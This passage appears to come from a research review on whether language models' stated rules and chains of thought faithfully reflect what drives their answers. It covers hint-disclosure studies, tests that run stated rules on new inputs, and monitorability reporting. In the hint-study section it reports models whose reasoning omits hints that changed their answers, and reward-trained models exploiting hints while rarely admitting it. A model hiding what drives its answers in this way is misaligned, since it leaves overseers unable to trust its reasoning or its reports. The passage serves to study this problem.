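| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Predicting behaviour | Judging behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
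| None | 28.9% | 26.2% | 27.5% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | – | – |
| Brief training | 37.1% | – | – |
| Answered examples | 66.0% | 14.0% | 40.0% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% | 33.7% | 51.7% |

The reminder is the most informative row because it raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour by 34 points, even though Llama could already report almost everything in it. When Llama answered directly, it did not use relevant information that it could report. Besides restating a fact, the reminder made the task easier by drawing attention to the fact the question depended on.

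Recovery was far from complete. The best combined score was barely above chance, and the answered examples made judgements worse. Saxena and colleagues point out that recovery does not prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed, nor does a remaining error prove it lacks the capacity. The gap ranged from 21 to 72 points across three models on SimpleToM but was under 9 points on another benchmark. On a third, one model did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones.

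The prompts tested included an instruction to think step by step. On SimpleToM, the reminder worked best for all three models. The step-by-step instruction worked best only on DynToM, a test of beliefs that change over time, where it raised Llama's overall accuracy from 19.7% to 24.5%.

### What each account predicts

The three accounts lead to different expectations about the methods that people use to improve rule application.

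| Account | More written steps | More votes | A symbolic interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks understanding | Little gain, because each step repeats the misunderstanding | No gain when the same misunderstanding recurs | Little gain, because the model would put the wrong rule into code |
| Explaining and executing are separate | Some gain when writing the steps puts the procedure into the text | Gain only if the wrong answers vary | Large gain |
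| The model understands but executes imperfectly | Gain if each step is easy and the number of steps is moderate | Gain if the errors are random slips | Large gain |

Exact rules have been applied much more accurately by interpreters than by the models that wrote them. Small Qwen models wrote nearly perfect code for rules about words but could not apply the same rules to a list of 15 words themselves, and GPT-4's MiniSCAN grammars worked much better when a parser applied them than when GPT-4 did. These results are evidence against a simple lack of understanding in those tasks, but they do not distinguish between the other two accounts, which both predict them.

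The flat results from voting in 2023 count against the view that GPT-4's errors are mainly random slips. None of the three accounts predicts that writing out steps will make a model worse at applying a short rule, so each needs an extra assumption to explain the drop on ACRE with step-by-step prompting. One possible assumption is that the model is biased toward answering "undetermined" after discussing uncertain objects.

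Changing the rule would better separate the last two accounts. If explanation and execution are disconnected, editing a stated rule should change the answers little. The *MALRULELIB* results on students' mistakes suggest that descriptions can steer execution, though unreliably, and that trained reasoning may strengthen the connection. Each account could also be right about different failures, and Llama's below-chance scores on SimpleToM look quite unlike a forgotten carry in arithmetic.

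### Hints that change the answer

Even when a model states the right rule and gives the right answer, its written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

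In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues turned this into a measurement for reasoning models. A model first answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt. If its answer changes to match the hint, the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{answers changed by the hint whose reasoning acknowledges it}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}.$$

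When a hint changes a model's answers, the disclosure rate is the share of those cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, a visual pattern marking the correct option, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are not evidence that an argument is complete. When models were trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

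Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 35,900 trials. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Disclosure was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for a user's suggested answer (53.9%).

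A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that the models suppress the information. This inference goes further than the evidence, since final answers are short and usually omit most of the thinking, and a keyword can appear in a passage that doesn't admit any influence. The difference still matters to users who see only the final answer.

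These rates depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. When the hint was a user's suggestion, two of the classifiers agreed hardly more often than chance. A difference of a few points between studies therefore means little.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection. A chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete but still accurate in what it contains. When the researchers sampled 16 chains per question and counted a mention of the hint in any one of them, the small model gemma-3-4b-it scored close to 0.9 with a hint from a "professor", while two other models stayed below 0.5. This standard is lenient, because if each chain independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of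 the time. Someone who reads a single chain would usually miss the hint, whether that chain is called "unfaithful" or "incomplete".

Hint tests show that something is missing from the reasoning, but not whether the written steps affected the answer. To test that, researchers alter the steps. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. How much the answers depended on the text varied widely by task. An inserted mistake might replace "carry 1" with "carry 0" in the sum 29 + 57, which should change the answer from 86 to 76 if the model is using its written steps. If the answer stays at 86, the model may have corrected the mistake or worked out the sum without the text.

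### Running the stated rule on new inputs

A stated rule allows a more direct check than a general explanation does, because a rule makes predictions. The test has four steps:

1. Record the model's rule before collecting any new answers.
2. Turn the rule into a program, and have a person check the translation without looking at the model's answers.
3. Choose new inputs, including some on which the stated rule and its likely rivals give different outputs.
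4. Compare the program's outputs with the *model's* answers, not with the correct answers.

Suppose the true rule is "keep the first item", and the model states it correctly.

| New list | Output of the stated rule | Output of "keep the smallest item" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 9, 4] | [2] | [2] | [2] |
| [3, 6, 7] | [3] | [3] | [3] |
| [7, 4, 9, 2] | [7] | [2] | [2] |
| [5, 8, 1] | [5] | [1] | [1] |

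"Keep the smallest item" predicts the model's behaviour better than its stated rule does, but only the last two lists show this, because the model gets the first two right. Whether an answer is correct therefore doesn't establish whether the model followed its stated rule. A different rule, a copied hint or luck could have produced a correct answer, and a model that gave a wrong one may have made a mistake while applying the rule.

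In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) ran a test of this kind on GPT-4. The model had to work out from labelled examples which objects count as "wudsy", an invented word. The objects varied in size, colour and shape, and a typical rule was that an object is wudsy if it is blue or small, but not both. Before labelling each new set of objects, GPT-4 stated the rule it had inferred. The researchers converted these rules to Python, using GPT-3.5 for a first draft, and checked the conversions by hand.

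| | 34 rules about an object's own features | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that matched GPT-4's stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% (sample of 16 rules) |
| Final stated rules that were correct | 44.1% | 0% (all 78 rules) |
| Accuracy on later objects, stating a rule | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy on later objects, without stating a rule | 98.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 followed its rules closely even when they were wrong. For one concept that covered blue circles, it stated the rule "large and blue", which fits 85% of the labels it had seen. Graders of ConceptARC puzzles likewise found that grids matched the stated rule more than 90% of the time.

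The rules and the labels would agree to some extent even if there were no link between them, because two things that are usually right will usually agree. GPT-4's stated rules accounted for about 90% of past labels in the left-hand column and 77% in the right-hand one. If the errors in its rules and labels had been unrelated, the two would have agreed about 85% and 60% of the time. The right-hand column is therefore much stronger evidence of a link. Rules that were always wrong still matched the labels 95.5% of the time, so GPT-4 must have been making the same mistakes in both.

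### What agreement does and does not establish

Loo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's rules and labels probably come from a common representation. A simpler explanation is that the written rule may have guided the labels without describing how GPT-4 would otherwise have classified the objects. GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels in the same response, so the rule was part of its input when it produced them.

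The last two rows of the table support this reading. GPT-4 was about five points more accurate when it did not have to state a rule, so it probably classified the objects differently. The result fits the idea of an explicit and an implicit route to an answer. It also means that asking for a rule can change the behaviour the rule is supposed to explain. To test whether a rule describes a model's direct answers, an experimenter should collect the labels in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the rule.

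When a model's answers agree with a rule, the rule predicts its answers on inputs like those in the test. The rule may still be incorrect, as GPT-4's wrong rules show, and agreement does not identify the model's internal process. If the only shapes are circles, triangles and rectangles, "not a circle" and "a triangle or a rectangle" always give the same labels, so labels alone cannot show which one the model computes. A new shape would distinguish the two rules, but the earlier results would not predict how the model labels it.

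The number of inputs also limits the conclusion. If a rule predicts all 30 of a model's answers, the two could still disagree on almost 10% of inputs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty easy inputs on which every plausible rule gives the same output would be even weaker evidence.

When a model's answer disagrees with its stated rule, asking the same question several times helps to show whether the model slipped or is following a different rule. An experimenter can test whether the written rule affects the answer by editing the rule. If changing "first" to "last" changes the answer for [7, 4, 9, 2] from [7] to [2], the model is using the text, at least in that prompt.

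### Explanations that no program can run

Many explanations are too loose to turn into code. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, replaced the program with other language models. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it predicts whether a patient has heart disease from a short profile. Five other models then predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

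$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations helped for every model, and the conclusion held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Stronger reasoning settings added little.

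Even the best explanations removed only about a third of the prediction errors, so they still left a lot out. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The first answer had looked entirely consistent with its explanation, so the problem was visible only after the swap.

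Users can rarely find such results for the model they are using. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores from tests that plant hints, alter or remove reasoning steps, or paraphrase the reasoning to expose any information hidden in its wording. It found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of these scores. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness evaluations but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports.
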